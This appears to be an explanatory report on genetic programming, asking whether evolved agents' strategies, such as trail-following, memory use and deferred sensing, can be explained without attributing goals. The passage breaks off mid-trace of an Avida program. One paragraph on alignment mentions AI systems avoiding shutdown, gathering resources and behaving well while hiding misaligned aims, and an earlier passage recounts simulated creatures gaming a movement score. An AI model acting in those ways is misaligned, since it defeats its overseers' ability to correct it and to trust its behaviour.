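# Strategies that emerge in evolved agents, and whether they can be explained without goals

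## Genetic programming, and what "goal" can mean for an evolved agent

Genetic programming is a search method that evolves computer programs. An experimenter chooses the instructions that programs can contain and a way to score the programs. A computer then generates a population of random programs, scores them, picks the better ones as parents, and recombines or alters their code to make the next population. The experimenter does not write the final program. Researchers have used the method for curve fitting, circuit design and industrial control. They have also used it to produce controllers for agents, which are simulated or physical bodies that sense their surroundings and act in them.

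People watching some of these agents attribute purposes to them, such as looking for the trail or going back for the box, although nobody wrote those behaviors into the code. Because the code is sometimes short enough to fit on half a page, evolved agents are a good case for asking what, if anything, attributing purposes to them adds to a description of the code.

### One generation, step by step

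In the most common form of genetic programming, a program is a tree. The branching points are functions, which take other parts of the program as arguments, and the leaves are terminals, which take none. For an agent, the leaves are mostly actions, and the functions determine which actions happen and in what order.

A much-used example is the "artificial ant". In *Evolution and Co-Evolution of Computer Programs to Control Independently-Acting Agents*, Koza put the ant on a grid of 32 by 32 cells, where an ant that leaves on one side comes back on the opposite side. Stones on 89 of the 1,024 cells form a winding trail with gaps of up to three stones, some of them at corners. The ant can sense only whether the cell directly in front of it holds a stone. Koza gave the programs five instructions, whose names are simplified here. IF-STONE runs its first argument if there is a stone ahead and its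 second if there is not. SEQUENCE runs its arguments in order. FORWARD moves the ant, and LEFT and RIGHT turn it.

Instruction sets of this kind are still in use. *Mutation Without Variation* (Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky, 2026) uses a language for grid agents that adds a loop, the logical operators AND, OR and NOT, and separate tests for walls, hazards and resources in front of the agent or to either side.

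With instructions like these, an agent can respond to what it senses now but cannot store what it sensed earlier. Teller (1994), in *The Evolution of Mental Models*, removed that limit by adding two instructions, READ and WRITE, that let an evolved program store information in 20 memory cells and retrieve it later. His agents pushed boxes around a 6-by-6 grid, and programs that made good use of memory quickly and permanently displaced the ones that only reacted. Djavaherpour (2025), in *Optimizing Genetic Programming Agents with TPG and Memory Structures*, studies how to design such memory for tasks in which an agent cannot sense everything it needs when it acts.

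A run begins with generation 0, a population of trees that the computer assembles at random from the available instructions. Most do very badly, for example by turning on the spot forever or walking in a straight line. The simulator runs each program repeatedly until its ant has used 400 time steps, then counts the stones the ant has reached. That count is the fitness function, the score by which the method selects programs.

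The next step is selection, now usually done by tournament. The computer draws a few programs at random and makes the highest-scoring one a parent, then holds another tournament if it needs a second parent. Suppose one ant program reaches all 89 stones while the population averages three. Under fitness-proportionate selection, the older scheme that Koza used, this program would be chosen as a parent at about thirty times the average rate. In tournaments of seven, it is chosen at about seven times the average rate, so its descendants take longer to crowd out the other programs. Tournaments also magnify small differences, because only the ranking matters and a program that is better by a single stone still wins.

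Crossover makes children out of two parents by swapping branches. In one of Koza's runs a program with a perfect score turned up in the seventh generation. With the simplified names, it looks like this:

```
IF-STONE
├─ FORWARD
└─ SEQUENCE
   ├─ RIGHT
   ├─ IF-STONE
   │  ├─ FORWARD
   │  └─ LEFT
   └─ SEQUENCE
      ├─ LEFT
      ├─ IF-STONE
      │  ├─ FORWARD
      │  └─ RIGHT
      └─ FORWARD
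```

If there is a stone ahead, the ant steps onto it, and the pass is over. If not, it turns right and steps forward if it finds a stone there; otherwise it turns back. Then it does the same on the left. Whatever it has found, it finishes the pass with one step forward, which carries it over gaps.

As a hypothetical example, crossover could have produced this tree from two parents, A and B. Parent A checks ahead and to the right but cannot check the left, so it walks off the trail at a left-hand corner. Parent B steps forward without checking ahead, then checks the left.

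```
Parent A:  (IF-STONE FORWARD
             (SEQUENCE RIGHT (IF-STONE FORWARD LEFT)
               FORWARD))                              <- cut

Parent B:  (SEQUENCE FORWARD
             (SEQUENCE LEFT (IF-STONE FORWARD RIGHT)
               FORWARD))                              <- cut
```

The computer picks one point in each tree at random and swaps the branches at those points. Suppose it picks the final FORWARD in parent A and the whole inner SEQUENCE in parent B. One child is then the perfect program above. The other is parent B with a FORWARD in place of its inner SEQUENCE, so its ant takes two steps forward, repeatedly, and walks in a straight line until its time runs out. The computer doesn't consider what either branch does. The swap still works because any branch can legally replace any other, so every child is a program that runs, even if it performs badly.

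Mutation alters a single parent. The computer picks a random point in the tree, deletes the branch below it, and grows a new random branch there. In typical set-ups, crossover produces 90% or more of the children and mutation about 1%, while some parents pass into the next generation unchanged. Koza's ant runs used no mutation. Crossover produced 90% of each generation and copying produced the rest.

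Some researchers now use a large language model to mutate programs. Gurkan and colleagues ran chains of 300 such mutations with no selection, and found that in 87% of the chains, more than 93% of the mutations led back to a program structure that the chain had already visited. Ordinary random mutation showed no comparable narrowing. This bears on the question of purposes because a language model's training data include much human-written code. If its mutations lean towards familiar forms, claiming that nobody wrote a given strategy into the program requires more care than it did for Koza's ants.

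Scoring, selection and variation then repeat until a program is good enough or the run reaches its generation limit. With 1,000 programs per generation and 51 generations per run, Koza got a perfect ant in 43% of 111 runs. The probability that eight independent runs all fail is 0.57 to the eighth power, or about 1%, so he estimated that near-certain success would take eight runs, or 408,000 programs.

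### Four things that people call the agent's goal

Someone who asks what the ant's goal is could be asking about any of four things.

One meaning of "goal" is the experimenter's fitness function. For the ant, this is the count of stones, which the simulator keeps. The ant's thirteen instructions don't count stones, and they couldn't, because the program has no memory. The score may also fail to match what the experimenter wanted. Lehman (2019), in *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety*, retells the case of Karl Sims, who evolved the bodies of simulated creatures and rewarded them for moving forward, hoping they would evolve ways of getting about. Early attempts produced tall, rigid bodies that fell or somersaulted forward. "To walk" would describe what Sims wanted and "to move forward" would describe his score, but neither describes what is going on inside the creature.

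People also speak of what a piece of code is for. The part of the ant's program that checks the left may have spread because earlier copies kept ants on the trail at left-hand corners. If so, keeping ants on the trail there is its selected function, meaning the effect for which selection kept those copies. Reading the program alone can't establish this, because it depends on the program's ancestors. Evolved programs also tend to carry code that doesn't affect the agent's behavior, and such code may have no selected function.

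A goal can also be a state inside the program that represents an outcome. An agent with memory cells could store the coordinates of a target square, compare them with its own position at every pass, and move to reduce the difference. The stored values would represent something that has not happened yet and would steer the agent towards it. The ant has no such state. Memory alone does not show that an agent has a goal in this sense. If a lamp seen at the start of a corridor determines which way an agent turns at the end, the agent must retain some trace of the lamp, but it may store nothing about where the turn leads.

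Finally, an observer can ascribe an aim to the agent. Anyone who watches the perfect ant will conclude that it is trying to follow the trail. This description is natural and predicts quite well, but it also fits agents that work differently. Before Koza's work, Jefferson, Collins and colleagues had evolved an ant for the same trail as a finite automaton, a device that moves between numbered internal states (theirs could have up to 32) according to what it senses. It also reached all 89 stones. An observer would ascribe the same aim to both ants, yet the automaton carries a state over from one step to the next, while Koza's program starts every pass afresh. Behaviour also does not settle which aim to ascribe, since "it wants to get to the end of the trail" and "it wants to visit as many stones as it can" fit the same 400 steps equally well.

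These four can easily occur separately, and much confusion comes from treating one as another. The most common mistake is probably inferring the internal state from the fitness function, as when someone reasons that because selection rewarded stones, the ant must want stones.

### Mechanistic explanation and goal-based description

A mechanistic explanation is an account of how a system's parts, their activities and their organisation produce its behaviour. The ant's parts are thirteen instructions and a sensor that reaches one cell. Their activities are sensing, turning and stepping, and their organisation is the tree, which determines when each activity happens. Organisation matters as much as the parts do. Swapping LEFT and RIGHT in the innermost SEQUENCE keeps the same thirteen instructions but produces an ant that checks the right twice and never checks the left.

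Explanation in this sense requires more than successful prediction. A falling barometer predicts a storm but does not cause it. Someone who asks for a mechanism may want to know which parts produce the ant's behaviour now, or how selection and crossover put those parts together.

A goal-based description explains behaviour by the outcome the agent is said to aim at. An example is, "The ant is following the trail, and at a gap it looks for where the trail goes on." This description mentions none of the agent's parts, and it would be just as true of the automaton.

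This report's question is whether mechanistic explanation can do everything goal-based description does, including predicting what an agent will do in an untested setting and stating what agents with different internal mechanisms have in common. For the ant, the mechanism seems sufficient for prediction. If a stone lies two cells to the ant's left, with bare ground between, the ant will walk past because its sensor does not reach that far. Someone who had described the ant as trying to collect every stone would have expected a detour. But the ant is an easy case because its program has only thirteen instructions. Koza let crossover build trees up to 15 levels deep, which leaves room for tens of thousands of instructions. At that size, a complete and correct list of what each part does may still leave a reader unable to predict the next move, while the goal-based description remains one sentence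 long.

Whether behaviour can be explained without goals matters in practice to AI alignment researchers, who try to get AI systems to do what their designers intend. Many arguments about advanced AI assume that a system has some goal and then predict what it would do, for instance gather resources or avoid shutdown, since these help with almost any goal. Such arguments are only as strong as the case for predicting behaviour from goals. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that a system with misaligned objectives may behave well for as long as that serves them, so good behaviour is not enough to establish what a system's goals are. It also describes the present evidence for deliberate scheming by AI systems as limited and often anecdotal. Evaluators have nonetheless begun to grade systems on their goals. *Defining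 AI Agents* (2026), a survey of criteria and benchmarks, describes a protocol by Chiappetta and Mahari that grades "purpose" on a scale from "no goal representation" to keeping a goal despite distractors. The lowest grade describes the system's internals, but the tests measure behaviour, such as whether actions stay consistent from turn to turn, so the scale requires evidence that the two are linked. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) finds problems with both kinds of evidence, because behavioural measures depend on how the researcher defines "goal" and "agent", and probes of a system's internals depend on what its internal states mean.

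There are four main views of goals in evolved agents. The first is that the mechanism is enough to explain what an agent does, and talk of goals is at best a convenient shorthand. The second follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett, whose "intentional stance" means predicting a system by treating it as a rational holder of beliefs and desires. Its supporters argue that goal descriptions capture a real pattern that an account of the parts leaves out. The third is that goals are internal states, so you have to examine an agent's internals to find out whether it has one. The fourth is that goals come from the history of selection, so what an agent's code is for depends on what earlier copies of that code did.

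## How evolved programs come to put a task off until later

Some evolved agents choose actions based on something they sensed earlier but no longer sense. "Deferred task execution" is a descriptive label for any such behaviour, not an established term. The nearest term in psychology is prospective memory, which means remembering to do something later. That term assumes a person who intends to act, while this label leaves open whether the agent intends anything. Within genetic programming, *Evolving Hierarchical Memory-Prediction Machines in Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (Kelly, Voegerl and colleagues, 2021) gives a close description. In its account, an agent has to store useful parts of what it senses at one time step, then combine them with what it senses some steps later to choose an action.

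### Three programs for one corridor

A corridor with a lamp makes a simple example. An agent starts at one end. In the first time step a lamp lights up, on the left in half the trials and on the right in the other half, and then stays dark. After four more steps the agent reaches a fork, where it must turn to the side the lamp was on. The fitness function is the share of trials in which it turns the correct way. Here are three hypothetical programs, all of which walk forward when no other line applies:

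```
Program A
  at the fork:         turn left

Program B
  lamp on the left:    WRITE 1 to the memory cell
  lamp on the right:   WRITE 2 to the memory cell
  at the fork:         READ the cell; turn left on 1, right on 2

Program C
  lamp on the left:    step over to the left-hand wall
  lamp on the right:   step over to the right-hand wall
  afterwards:          follow the nearest wall and turn where it turns
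```

Program A ignores the lamp and scores 0.5. Programs B and C both score 1.0, and both defer: the lamp decides a turn that comes after the lamp has gone dark. Program B keeps the lamp's side in a memory cell. Program C has no memory cell and doesn't need one, because the agent's position preserves the information. Whichever wall it is walking along is the side the lamp was on. (Some evolved robots do store a cue in their position like this.)

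Once a program like B or C exists, selection spreads it fast. Suppose one program in a population of 100 scores 1.0, the other 99 score 0.5, and the computer picks parents by tournaments of seven, drawn with replacement. The good program enters 1 − 0.99⁷, or 6.8%, of the tournaments and wins all of those. Over 100 tournaments it wins about seven on average, and the chance that it wins none is below 0.1%. If each winner passed into the next generation unchanged, there would be about seven copies after one generation, 40 after two and 97 after three. Crossover and mutation will break some copies, so a real takeover is slower. But this is consistent with how quickly memory-using programs took over in Teller's box-pushing runs.

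The hard part is getting the first copy. Program B needs a write and a read that match, and neither gains anything without the other:

| What the program does | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither writes nor reads (program A) | 0.5 |
| Writes the lamp's side but never reads it | 0.5 |
| Reads the cell at the fork but never writes to it | 0.5 |
| Writes and reads, but turns to the wrong side | 0.0 |
| Writes and reads, and turns to the correct side (program B) | 1.0 |

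A program that reads without writing always gets the cell's starting value, so it turns the same way every time, like program A. Selection can't favour either half of program B alone over having neither. A program that has both halves but reverses the sides scores zero, so selection removes it at once, even though one swap would give it a perfect score.

Suppose, for illustration, that variation produces a working write in one child in 1,000 and a working read in one child in 1,000. If each raised the score by itself, a population of 100 would have to wait about ten generations for the first and about ten more for the second. If both had to appear in the same child, the odds would be one in a million and the wait would be about 10,000 generations. The true wait should lie somewhere in between. A write without a read doesn't lower the score in the corridor, so programs that contain one can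 persist by chance, and crossover may later supply the read. But in a population of 100, a new variant that doesn't affect the score has only a 1% chance of ever taking over.

Program C has a similar gap, since wall-following alone also scores 0.5. But its parts are more likely to be useful for something else. If programs lose points for bumping into walls, wall-following will probably have spread already, and one more change, stepping towards a lit lamp, raises the score from 0.5 to 1.0.

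In the experiments below where agents evolved to defer a task, the set-up usually supplied part of what evolution would otherwise have to find by chance to produce program B.

### Andre's map-makers

*The Automatic Programming of Agents that Learn Mental Models* (Andre, 1995) presents a method called MAPMAKER, in which an agent consists of several program parts that share a memory. In the test problem, which is collecting gold, one part makes a map of the world and stores it in the memory, and the other uses the map to find the gold. The gold that the first part records can therefore determine where the agent goes later.

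*The Evolution of Agents that Build Mental Models and Create Simple Plans* (Andre, 1995) describes worlds that were grids of 2 by 2, 4 by 4 and 8 by 8 cells. The map-maker and the map-user were separate trees. The memory was a grid with the same layout as the world, and it wrapped around at the edges. The instructions included two kinds of loop, one with a counter, and an instruction for incrementing memory. Only the map-users could have subroutines that evolved along with them.

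Andre chose parents by tournaments of eight. He replaced programs a few at a time instead of a whole generation at once, and chose which to delete by tournaments of two. Deletion was a much weaker filter than parent selection, since a poor program would often meet a worse one and survive. This weaker filter may have helped, because programs with only one working half would stay in the population longer.

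The method produced programs that stored simple representations of their surroundings and used them to make simple plans. The programs beat random search, and some solved the general problem even though Andre had evolved them on a limited set of test cases. The general solutions are the most informative result, because a program that had only stored the positions of the gold in its training worlds would fail in a new world, while one that makes a new map each time can succeed.

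Andre decided that there would be a map-maker and a map-user, and he laid out the memory so that each place in the world had a counterpart in it. Evolution had to find what to mark in the memory, when to mark it, and how to turn the marks into moves. This is still an achievement, since a map-user can only work with marks that the map-maker writes, but it's a much smaller step than inventing a map from a blank set of memory cells.

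Andre also suggests that simple strategies tend to dominate more complex ones. This may be because a map helps little when searching without one takes few moves. His smallest world has four cells, all of which an agent can visit in three moves, and his largest has 64.

### Programs that remember positions to work out speeds

Kelly and colleagues evolved agents to control six standard simulated devices, without dividing their programs into writers and readers. One device is a cart that must keep a pole balanced by moving left and right. Another is a pendulum that the agent must swing up and hold upright. The others are a pendulum with two links, a cart that must reach the centre of its track, and two versions of a car that must get up a hill.

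The experimenters hid all the speeds. At each step the agent received two numbers, which were positions or angles (if a device had only one of these, the second number was random). The agent therefore needed memory, because a pole leaning slightly to the left may need opposite pushes depending on whether it is falling or swinging back up. Working out a speed takes at least two observations from different steps, so the agent had to remember the earlier one. The experimenters also did not tell the agent which device it was controlling, so it had to infer this from how the numbers changed.

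Each program is a list of instructions that act on registers, which are numbered memory cells. There are 16 operations, including arithmetic, sines and cosines, logarithms, and two that flip the sign of a number if it is smaller or larger than another. Each program has eight private registers, which the system clears every time the program runs. It can also use eight shared registers, which the system clears only at the start of an episode. Anything that has to survive from one step to the next must go into a shared register.

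A team consists of several programs. At each step, all of a team's programs run and each produces a number. The program with the highest number either determines the action or hands over to another team. Over the generations, teams that evolved separately become parts of larger structures, which Kelly and colleagues call tangled program graphs.

In this design, programs can progress from writing to a register to reading it back more easily than in the corridor. Any arithmetic instruction can put its result into a shared register, so writes are common from the start. For devices that take a force of variable strength, the system also reads that force from one of the shared registers, so a write to this register can raise the score before the program has any instruction that reads it at a later step. Partial solutions probably help too. A crude estimate of speed should keep a pole up a little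 longer than no estimate would, whereas a crude memory of the lamp's side doesn't help until it affects the turn.

Each of ten runs began with 1,000 random teams. After about 1,000 generations, the best agent from the most successful run reached roughly 90% of the best single-device agents' scores on all six devices. Five of the ten runs produced an agent that reached at least 60%. Kelly and colleagues also compared their best agent with the leaders of a public ranking, each of which had learned only one device and could observe the speeds. Their agent reached at least 90% of the leader's score on four devices and about 80% and 75% on the other two.

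The agent needed memory to do this. When Kelly and colleagues repeated the evolution but cleared every register before each execution, the best agent stayed well below 50% of the single-device scores on all six devices. The successful agent had 216 shared registers, and on each device the contents of one of them followed the hidden speed. The same register did so on two of the devices. This is good evidence that memory contained information about speed, but picking the best match out of 216 registers makes the match look stronger than it is. A register can also follow the speed without affecting the action, so tracing or a knock-out is needed to show that it has an effect.

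The delay in these tasks can be as short as one step, so they are a mild case of deferral. But they have the same structure as program B. The agent stores an observation in memory, can no longer sense it, and then uses the stored observation to help choose an action.

### Robots that put off looking

An agent can also put off sensing. Atkin and Cohen (1993), in *Genetic Programming to Learn an Agent's Monitoring Strategy*, evolved programs for a simulated robot that had to get as close as possible to an obstacle without touching it. The robot measured the distance ahead with sonar, but the readings were noisier at longer distances. Every action used energy, including taking a reading, and the penalty for a collision was very high. After each reading, the program therefore had to set how far the robot would move before the next one, far enough to save energy but not so far that it crashed.

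Each program was a string of 30 commands, which could move or turn the robot, point it towards the goal, take a sonar reading (MONITOR), repeat other commands, or test a condition. Atkin and Cohen had designed MONITOR to store the reading as well as take it, so only a use for the stored number had to evolve. A loop could use that number as its count.

One evolved program did the following, leaving out the commands with no effect:

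```
repeat 4 times:
    face the goal
    MONITOR                            (stores the distance)
    MOVE
    if the stored distance is 0.5 or less, stop
    repeat (stored distance) times:
        repeat 4 times: MOVE           (0.1 units per MOVE)
```

The robot makes four moves of 0.1 units for every unit of distance it measures, so it covers 40% of the distance and then measures again. If the obstacle is 10 units away and the readings are accurate, it travels about 4 units before the second reading, 2.4 before the third and 1.4 before the fourth. Atkin and Cohen call this strategy proportional reduction. The single MOVE near the top of the program adds a small fixed distance each time, and they think it may be a leftover that did too little harm for selection to remove.

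The obvious alternative is periodic monitoring, in which the robot looks at fixed intervals. To cover 32 units, a robot that looks every 5 units takes about six readings. A robot that always covers half the remaining distance also takes about six, since it looks at the start and then after successive moves of 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1 units. But doubling the distance roughly doubles the number of readings the periodic robot needs, while adding only one for the other robot.

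People face the same problem when they have something in the oven and no reliable clock. Atkin and Cohen describe an experiment by the psychologists Ceci and Bronfenbrenner, in which children had to take cupcakes out of an oven before they burned. Ten-year-olds checked at regular intervals, while fourteen-year-olds used a form of proportional reduction, shortening the interval between checks as time went on. In *Monitoring in Embedded Agents* (1995), Atkin and Cohen later gave the name "cupcake problems" to a wide class of tasks in which this strategy beats periodic monitoring. They support this claim with a mathematical argument and experiments.

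In the 1993 study, Atkin and Cohen evolved populations of 800 programs at five levels of sonar noise and three ranges of distance, with ten runs for each combination. The table gives the strategy of the best program for each combination. The number after "proportional" is the share of the measured distance that the robot covers before it looks again or, if it looks only once, before it stops.

| Distance to obstacle | No noise | Noise 0.5 | Noise 1 | Noise 2 | Noise 3 |
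|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 units | squared; looks once | proportional, 0.7; looks once | squared; looks once | proportional, 0.5; looks once | only checks whether the obstacle is there; looks once |
| 5–10 units | squared | proportional plus a fixed distance | proportional, 0.4 | never looks | never looks |
| 12–18 units | proportional plus a fixed distance | proportional, 0.7 | proportional plus a fixed distance; looks once | proportional plus a fixed distance | proportional plus a fixed distance |

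"Squared" means that the robot moves in proportion to the square of the measured distance. Atkin and Cohen suspect that evolution had only fitted these programs to the particular distances in the trials.

Some form of proportional reduction scored highest in almost every condition. Periodic monitoring evolved in several of the noisy conditions but always scored slightly lower. As Atkin and Cohen had predicted, robots with noisier sonars moved more cautiously, covering 70% of the distance at the lowest noise level and 40% at the next. However, there are too few clean cases to be confident in this trend, and the 50% figure at noise level 2 comes from a robot that looked only once.

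Not all the programs were optimal. A robot with a noiseless sonar needs only one reading, yet some of the best programs for such sonars took several, and Atkin and Cohen could see no advantage in this. Two of the short-distance programs never hit the obstacle in their 12 training trials but hit it once or twice in 36 new ones. An evolved program therefore cannot be assumed to follow the ideal strategy for its task.

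Atkin and Cohen (1994), in *Learning monitoring strategies*, were more pessimistic. They called their results mixed and reported that monitoring strategies were often difficult to evolve, even though they performed better. They attributed this to their deliberately general command language, in which monitoring strategies were only a small part of the behaviours it could express. The energy used by looking may have made this worse. In the corridor, a write that no instruction reads doesn't lower the score, but a robot that takes a sonar reading and ignores it uses energy, so it scores lower than an otherwise identical robot that never looks. Selection therefore removes sonar readings from programs that don't already have instructions for using them.

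### Long trips without memory or a score

All the agents so far evolved under a fitness function, a score that an experimenter had chosen. *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments* (Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that evolved without one. They live on a grid and need water, energy and biomass, the material their bodies are made of. An agent that has gathered enough can copy itself with small random changes, and one that runs out of what it needs soon dies. Selection still occurs because agents that gather more leave more copies. John (2026), in *What Happens When AI Isn’t Trained, But Evolves?*, an article from Harvard's Kempner Institute, quotes the project's leader, Aaron Walsman, as saying that an agent changes only through mutation.

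A small neural network controls each agent, and there is no crossover, so these agents are not products of genetic programming in the strict sense. The networks have no memory, so each action depends only on what the agent senses at that moment and some randomness in choosing between actions. All agents can sense their own age and health, the resources they are carrying, and the resources in their cell. Some also have a compass, which shows which of four directions they are facing.

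Bejjani and colleagues' Beach world has water on one side and dry land on the other. In a typical run without the compass, agents wandered ashore, failed to find their way back and died, leaving their biomass on the land. After 50,000 steps the amount of uneaten biomass on land had nearly doubled. As biomass built up on land, the water could support fewer agents, and the population died out at around 185,000 steps. In a typical run with the compass, the same decline began, but at around 150,000 steps some agents started going back and forth between the water and the land, where they collected biomass. By 200,000 steps they had cleared the beach, and the population survived for the full two million steps.

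Bejjani and colleagues call these trips "mining", and count it as present in a run if the uneaten biomass on land falls at least 10% below its peak. Across five world sizes with four runs each, mining appeared in 17 of 20 runs with the compass and in one of 20 without it. In a larger set of 192 runs, they estimated that the compass increased the rate at which mining appeared about 35-fold, and that enlarging the grid from 128 by 128 cells to 512 by 512 increased it about sixfold. Larger worlds hold larger populations, which produce more mutations and are less likely to die out before a useful one appears.

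An agent that cannot remember where it is in a long round trip must turn back in response to something it can sense at that moment. The most likely trigger is its own water supply. Each action uses a little water, so the amount left roughly indicates how long ago the agent was last in the sea. A network that heads inland when the supply is high and towards the sea when it is low would produce the whole trip. The water supply would then serve the same purpose as the memory cell in program B, and the agent's earlier drink would determine when it turns back. This explanation is an inference from what the agents can sense. Mining is measured by the amount of biomass on land, which shows that agents are collecting it but not what makes any one of them turn around.

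This behaviour could evolve more gradually than it can in the corridor, because an agent benefits from going one cell ashore, eating and coming back, and benefits a bit more from going two cells. The agents' ancestors had also made the trips more rewarding by dying on land and leaving their biomass there.

The agents have no fitness function, so there is no score that could be mistaken for something they want. Anyone who says they are going ashore for food must therefore mean "goal" in another sense. The experimenters still had a large influence, because they made biomass a requirement for reproduction and put the land and the water in different places.

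### When deferral pays

These cases suggest three conditions that favour deferral. One is a delay between the cue and the act. If the lamp in the corridor stayed lit until the agent reached the fork, a program could score 1.0 without memory by turning towards the light. In the pendulum task of Kelly and colleagues, the need for memory changes partway through. For about the first 125 steps, the agent swings the pendulum back and forth and needs memory to judge its speed. Once the pendulum is upright, the current angle is nearly enough to keep it there, so memory matters much less.

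The delay can also be too long. Suppose program B's memory cell has a 10% chance of being erased at each step, and the program has to guess if that happens. After four steps the information survives in 66% of trials, so the score is about 0.83. After 20 steps it survives in only 12%, and the score is about 0.56, hardly better than always turning left.

The cue also has to be informative. If the lamp were always on the left, program A would be perfect. Atkin and Cohen varied the distance to the obstacle because, with a fixed distance, evolution would have found a program that moves exactly that far without checking for the obstacle.

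Putting a task off also requires something to carry the information across the delay. This can be a memory cell or, in suitable surroundings, the agent's position or body. Program C would fail in an open field, where there are no walls to follow. The agents of Bejjani and colleagues similarly depended on the shape of the land. On a 512-by-512 grid, agents with a compass evolved mining in all four runs on an island and all four on an isthmus, but in three of four runs around a channel and two of four around a lake. Bejjani and colleagues suggest that this is because walking straight east or west always leads back to water on the island and the isthmus, while the other two maps have no such simple rule. With only four runs on each map, the difference may be partly due to chance.

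The third condition is a penalty for acting or sensing too early. A robot that relies on its first noisy reading and drives the whole distance may crash, so it does better to leave the last part of the move until it has a better reading. Readings use energy, so it also does better to delay the next one. If they used none, the robot could take a reading after every move and would gain nothing from waiting.

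The same tradeoff can also favor not looking at all. At distances of 1 to 4 units, even the best programs looked only once, presumably because getting slightly closer didn't justify a second reading. At 5 to 10 units with the two noisiest sonars, the best programs never looked and instead steered past the obstacle on one side. One of them still contained everything that proportional reduction requires except the MONITOR command. Atkin and Cohen infer that its ancestors had used the strategy and that the lineage had then evolved away from it.

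## How researchers establish what an evolved program is doing

Atkin and Cohen could infer something about that robot's ancestors because its program was only 30 commands long and still contained most of the old monitoring code. Such analysis usually takes more work. Investigators tend to start with an agent's behaviour, which is easy to observe, and turn to the code when they can't answer their questions from behaviour alone.

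### Watching many runs

An agent can succeed once by luck, so researchers repeat the evolution with different random numbers to see how common a strategy is. They also test each winner on many trials to see which parts of its behaviour are regular.

Human observers are not neutral, though. Krawiec and Swan, in *Guiding Evolutionary Learning by Searching for Regularities in Behavioral Trajectories*, imagine two robots that have to find a power socket. Robot A makes little use of its camera but roams widely and sometimes reaches the socket. Robot B clearly reacts to what it sees, approaching brightly lit objects for instance, but this distracts it and it runs out of time. Robot A scores higher, yet most people would call robot B more intelligent.

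A study in Avida shows how much researchers can learn about an evolved program by watching it. Avida is a software world in which short programs copy themselves, with occasional errors, and compete for space. Each program has a single parent, so this is not strictly genetic programming, but nobody wrote the resulting code. In *A Case Study of the De Novo Evolution of a Complex Odometric Behavior*, Grabowski, Bryson and colleagues (2013) gave each program a private grid with a winding path of food. Some path cells held a cue to turn, and all the turns on any one path went the same way. A program could sense only the cell it was on. Each new path cell it reached doubled a bonus to its running speed, which let it copy itself sooner, and each step off the path cancelled one doubling.

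A program can't detect the end of the path without stepping past it, so Grabowski and colleagues thought the best strategy was to take one step off the end and stop. In one of their 50 populations, a program evolved that did this on left-turn paths. On right-turn paths it did better, walking to the end, turning round and retracing its steps without leaving the path.

The program measured distance, which biologists call odometry, although it appeared to detect where the path ended. Grabowski and colleagues tested this by making a right-turn path longer, and the program turned back before it reached the new end. Watching the program could not explain how it measured distance, and could also mislead. On an unfamiliar, longer right-turn path, the program seemed to do well because it followed the path all the way, but it never finished copying itself, which is a complete failure under selection.

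### Comparing the behaviour with a known best rule

Researchers can sometimes derive the best possible strategy mathematically and check how close an evolved program comes to it. Koza, Rice and Roughgarden (1992) did this in *Evolution of Food Foraging Strategies for the Caribbean Anolis Lizard Using Genetic Programming*. Their simulated lizard sits on a perch and decides, for each insect that appears, whether to chase it. While chasing a distant insect, it might miss a nearer one. The program's inputs are the insect's position, the abundance of insects and the lizard's running speed.

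In the simplest version the lizard catches everything it chases, and the best rule takes only a few lines to derive. Suppose it chases every insect within distance r and ignores the rest. Insects appear at rate a per unit of area in the half-circle in front of it, so the average wait for one within range is 2/(πar²). The average distance to such an insect is 2r/3, so at speed v the trip out and back takes 4r/(3v). The average time per insect is therefore

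T(r) = 2/(πar²) + 4r/(3v)

This is smallest when r³ = 3v/(πa). If insects become eight times as abundant, for example, the lizard should halve its range.

The best evolved programs came close to this rule, which is good evidence that they had solved the task but doesn't show how. A program could compute something like a cube root, or it could use a patchwork of special cases that happens to fit the speeds and abundances in the training trials. These two kinds of program would give the same answers in training but would differ on speeds and abundances outside the training range.

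When nobody knows the best rule, researchers can still make a weaker comparison. In *Emergence of Memory-Driven Command Neurons in Evolved Artificial Agents*, Aharonov-Barki, Beker and Ruppin (1999) evolved small neural networks to control foragers on a 30-by-30 grid. Thirty food items lay in a 10-by-10 zone in one corner, and 250 poison items lay all over the grid. The agents could sense objects in their own cell and the three cells ahead, but could tell food from poison only in their own cell. After 150 steps, an agent's score was the number of food items it had eaten minus the number of poison items, divided by 30.

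Aharonov-Barki and colleagues wrote the best memoryless program they could for this task and trained another memoryless controller by reinforcement learning. Evolved agents that could not sense their position beat both by a wide margin, which suggested that they had some kind of memory. A better memoryless program might have done as well, but later tests confirmed that the agents had memory.

### Removing code that has no effect

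Taking out the code that doesn't affect behaviour makes the rest of a program easier to read. Some of it can never run. In the ant's language from the first section, consider

```
(IF-STONE (IF-STONE FORWARD LEFT) RIGHT)
```

In the expression (IF-STONE (IF-STONE FORWARD LEFT) RIGHT), the ant reaches the inner test only if there is a stone ahead. It hasn't moved since the first test, so LEFT never runs, and the expression reduces to (IF-STONE FORWARD RIGHT). Other code runs but cancels itself out, like a left turn followed by a right turn. Removing these turns is riskier than removing code that never runs. They leave the ant facing the same way, but if turns use up time, they also leave it fewer steps for finding stones, so removing them could change how many it finds.

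Researchers who work with Avida usually replace an instruction with a blank one that does nothing, because deleting it would shift the instructions after it. That shift can change a program's behaviour even if the deleted instruction never runs. The step-counting program, for example, had 185 instructions, 29 of which never ran. One that did run looked up its own position in the program and used that number in a calculation, so deleting any instruction before it would have changed the behaviour.

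Researchers also have to test a shortened program under new conditions, because code that had no effect in training may matter there. For instance, it may handle an obstacle that the training trials didn't contain.

### Tracing execution and memory

A trace is a record of a program's states as it runs: which instruction ran, what each memory cell held, what the agent sensed and where it moved. It can answer the question that watching left open about the step-counter. The counting loop has 16 instructions, at positions 117 to 132. Leaving out some tests and copying instructions, it works like this:

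```
117        start of the loop
118        turn right by 45 degrees
123-124    sense this cell and store the result in CX
           (plain food = 0, right-turn cue = 2, left-turn cue = 4)
125        skip ahead by the number in CX
126        turn left by 45 degrees
128        store this instruction's own position, 128, in CX
129        step forward
130        add 1 to BX
131-132    if BX and CX differ, go back to 117
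```

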